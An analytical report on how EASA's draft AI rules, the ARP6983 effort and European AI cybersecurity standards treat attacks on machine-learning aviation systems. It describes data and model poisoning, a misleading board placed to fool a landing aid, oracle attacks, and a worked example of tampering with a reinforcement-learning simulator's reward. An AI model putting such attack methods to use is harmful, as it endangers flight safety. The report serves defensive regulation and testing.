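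### The proposal of November 2025

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to its title, quoted in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, so it combines the first two parts of the task. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it concerns AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and that it covers data-driven systems, including those built with machine learning.

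EASA presents the specifications as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes Article 15, which covers cybersecurity, so EASA has to address cybersecurity somewhere in the new framework. It also bases the task on Issue 2, which contains IS-01 to IS-03 and applies AMC 20-42 to machine learning. Keeping those three objectives would be the simplest way to connect the Act with existing security practice.

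EASA has not confirmed in its public summaries that it will keep the information security objectives. The summaries list AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects and have no separate heading for security. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA puts robustness testing and data controls under AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask how applicants protected their data sets and how operators will detect cyber threats after a system enters service. Applicants should therefore expect security questions under the new framework, but EASA may change the objectives' wording or numbering.

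If EASA moves security under AI assurance and treats an attack as one more robustness condition, applicants may test a few disturbed images and never consider who could gain access to the stored images. A reference to AMC 20-42 would prevent this, because its PISRA starts with assets, entry points and attackers.

EASA's suggested question about operational monitoring also combines data drift with deliberate attacks. If the landing aid became less accurate at one airport, the cause could be new paint on the runway, which would create data drift, a gradual or sudden difference between the images in training and those in service. A misleading board placed beside the runway by an attacker would produce similar figures. Adding training images would be a sensible response to the paint, but the attacker could be counting on images of the board being used for training. The monitoring staff need a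 rule for when to call in the security staff, and Part-IS could require one if the organisation's risk assessment includes the model.

### Comments and status

Member states raised doubts before publication. At the November 2025 meeting, Cyprus suggested that the rules might be out of date by 2027 because AI changes quickly. EASA answered that it was trying to speed up the work and was issuing special conditions for current AI in the meantime. Spain was concerned about the workload of national authorities and the need to train inspectors. EASA replied that it was concentrating on design, so national authorities were not yet the focus, although later extensions might require more training.

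The reply to Spain is reasonable for airborne equipment, which EASA certifies itself. It works less well for the security of a model in service, since national authorities supervise most airlines and maintenance companies under Part-IS. An inspector reviewing an airline's incident records should be able to recognise a report that might indicate a manipulated model.

*Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation training publisher Halldale, describes EASA's proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI in all aviation sectors. According to Halldale, EASA introduces technology-independent requirements, on matters such as transparency and human oversight, rather than adapting existing regulations. If EASA takes the same approach to security, applicants will need to know how the new requirements relate to AMC 20-42.

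AIN reported a three-month consultation period, but comments did not close until March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). On 10 September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting the agency's responses. A decision was planned for 2027, so the proposal was very probably still a draft in December 2026.

A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. Consultation on airworthiness, drones and air traffic management was planned for early 2026, but in September Ryan still described this proposal as a future step, so it has apparently been delayed. It may matter more for the landing aid than the first proposal, because it could determine whether the new specifications refer to CS provisions and AMC 20-42 or repeat parts of them in different words.

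### Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper

EASA kept extending its guidance while it worked on the rules. It published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The new issue adds two techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and a third level of AI called advanced automation.

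EASA's announcement covers technical scope and contains nothing specific about security, but the additions change what a security assessor must examine.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Suppose developers train an automatic landing function by deducting one point for every metre between the aircraft and the correct path. Flying the correct path earns 0, the best possible score. If an attacker alters the simulator to add 20 points whenever the aircraft passes a certain building 17 metres too low, flying low there earns 20 − 17 = 3 points, so training favours the dangerous path at that place.

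The attacker has poisoned the training without changing a stored image or label. Hashing each training image, as suggested for the landing aid, has no direct equivalent here because the simulator generates the experience during training. Developers would have to protect the simulator, the reward formula and the settings for each run. They could also have another team calculate rewards for recorded flights with a separate program, which would expose the extra 20 points if the recordings included the building.

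Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts, such as "if the runway is closed, do not propose it". An attacker could change a rule or a fact, but reviewers can read both, so ordinary configuration control and signatures offer more protection than they do for a neural network. Review gets harder as the number of rules grows, because a new rule that looks harmless may have unexpected effects in combination with others.

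Level 3 affects severity because the person responsible may be at a remote location or may not take part in the operation at all. If there is no pilot to continue the landing by eye, an attacker might cause an accident just by blanking the guidance. A threat condition classed as major in the assisted version could then become hazardous or catastrophic, with a higher SAL.

EASA's September paper also addresses AI tools used on the ground by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. At its AI conference that month, EASA displayed a tool that helps engineers with certification requirements. If an attacker altered such a tool to omit a security requirement, a reviewer who checked only the requirements it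 listed would miss the omission, so an independent check has to start from the regulation.

### The missing security chapter in ARP6983

Industry standards may affect applicants more than either of EASA's texts. SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's Working Group 114 have been drafting ARP6983 (ED-324), a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. If EASA recognises it in an AMC, applicants could use it to show compliance for machine learning, as they use DO-178C for conventional software.

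In February 2024, before the first issue of ARP6983, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the committees were considering only unintentional errors. Under that approach, ARP6983 would cover learning assurance and leave attacks to DO-326A and DO-356A.

The association considered those documents insufficient for machine learning, so it asked the two committees to include security in the first issue. It warned that without such guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their products had no vulnerabilities that affect safety, and authorities could not then approve them. It wanted the effort to be proportional to the risk, as with DALs and SALs, and suggested counting the protection of training data as part of learning assurance. It also noted that ground software has no security standard equivalent to those for aircraft, so an AI system for air traffic controllers would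 have even less guidance than the landing aid.

Employees of Boeing, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, which would have to follow the standard, wrote the association's paper. Manufacturers rarely ask for additional requirements, so their request is good evidence that the gap causes practical difficulty. The paper does not show how the committees have responded since. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still listed the two groups as EASA's partners during the NPA consultation. EASA's September 2026 overview of AI work does not mention the standard, so an applicant cannot yet count on the standard as a recognised route to approval.

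The FAA has said less about attacks on machine learning. The association reviewed a draft of the agency's 2024 AI roadmap and found that it did not specifically address cybersecurity. In the draft, the FAA agreed with EASA on starting with low-risk applications and advised designers to plan for the AI to fail, for example by learning the wrong thing. Such planning helps against poisoning if the backup does not depend on the same data, but the FAA did not ask anyone to look for an attacker. American applicants therefore have the general security process but little guidance on how to apply it to a model.

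### General standards for AI security

Two European standards developed outside aviation go into more detail. The first is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published as a draft in May 2026. They wrote it to support Article 15(5) and expect to publish the final version in January 2027. The next table compares its treatment of attacks with that in EASA's Issue 2.

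| Matter named in Article 15(5) | EASA's Issue 2 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named under IS-01 | Protective measures and poisoning tests |
| Model poisoning | Not named, though IS-01 is broad enough to cover it | Protective measures |
| Adversarial examples | Named under IS-01, with test cases under LM-13 | Protective measures and adversarial tests |
| Confidentiality attacks | Oracle attacks named under IS-01 | Protective measures and confidentiality tests |
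| Model flaws | Mainly learning assurance | Protective measures and tests that try to exploit the model |

For each of the five, the draft has separate provisions on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It also has sections on what testers should assume an attacker knows, on red-team tests that combine several attacks, and on acceptance criteria. EASA left these subjects largely open under IS-03. However, a standard for every industry can hardly specify the acceptable error in metres on a landing approach, so an aviation applicant would still have to set that limit.

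CEN-CENELEC accept that nobody can eliminate every risk and that some techniques are not mature enough for every kind of system. A provider may use alternative measures if it justifies them in its documentation. EASA similarly holds that no defence works in all cases.

The draft fits less well with aviation in how it defines risk, because it combines the size of a loss with its probability, while AMC 20-42 relies on the difficulty of an attack. Suppose nobody has placed a misleading board beside a runway, but a published design makes it easy to do. Under the draft, an assessor who looks at past events might give the board a low probability and accept the risk. Under AMC 20-42, the board counts as an easy attack, and the risk may be unacceptable. An applicant who used both documents would have to explain the different results.

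A product that follows a harmonised standard can also gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the law. The draft is not yet harmonised. Even if it is harmonised later, the presumption would probably not settle an aircraft certification, because EASA applies aviation rules. The agency could still recognise parts of the standard in an AMC, and it already works with the committee responsible.

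ETSI, another European standards body, finished the second standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles for the life of an AI system, from design to disposal. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code meant as the basis for an international standard. ETSI intends it as a baseline for AI systems in general, including those with deep neural networks.

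Its principles on the supply chain, infrastructure and documentation would suit a start-up outside Part-IS, whose customer could make the standard a condition of the contract. The standard also has a principle on disposal, which EASA's three objectives do not mention. The manufacturer could require owners to erase the model before they sell or scrap a landing aid. This would hinder oracle attacks on second-hand units, but not on units that the attacker bought new.

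The ETSI baseline cannot replace a PISRA because its principles apply equally to a shop's chatbot and a landing aid, and they do not tie the amount of testing to the severity of an accident. ETSI classes data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, whereas EASA lists poisoning and evasion separately, so a contract that asks only for "adversarial testing" may be ambiguous.

### One security process or separate requirements

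EASA and industry agree that machine learning needs specific security guidance. They have not yet decided whether to add it to the existing process or write separate requirements.

Supporters of a single process can point out that one attack can affect both the model and other software. An intruder with a maintenance laptop can alter either the weights or the ordinary software around them, and the same signature check guards both. Only an assessment of the whole aircraft can show how severe the result would be. If a separate team assessed the model under another standard, each team might assume that the other had addressed the risk from the laptop.

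Guidance is also easier to revise than a regulation. New attacks appear every year, while the committees took four years to replace DO-356 with DO-356A. A rule that prescribed a particular defence against poisoning could require applicants to keep using it after researchers had defeated it. Cyprus's worry that rules might be obsolete by 2027 supports EASA's softer approach.

Those who want separate requirements answer that a general duty to reduce risk does not specify what evidence to produce. Two competent assessors can score the same attack on a network differently, and an applicant can meet IS-03 with weak tests. Security engineers may know little about training, and the people who train models may never read DO-356A. Those people would see requirements in the machine-learning standard itself when they choose data, tools and test sets, while changes are still easy to make.

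They can also avoid mandating obsolete defences by prescribing tests instead of techniques. For example, a requirement could specify how much access testers have to the model and how independent they must be, whichever defence the applicant uses. prEN 18282 keeps flexibility in another way, by allowing alternatives that the provider can justify.

The two positions overlap, since both would allow one PISRA to determine the risks and a separate set of requirements to govern the tests on the model. CEN-CENELEC says its draft does not create a separate risk management system and should feed into an existing one. The Aerospace Industries Association wants security in the machine-learning standard but does not ask to replace DO-326A.

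If ARP6983 is published without security requirements while EASA's specifications are still general, early applicants will have to negotiate their tests project by project under special conditions, as Boeing did for the 787.
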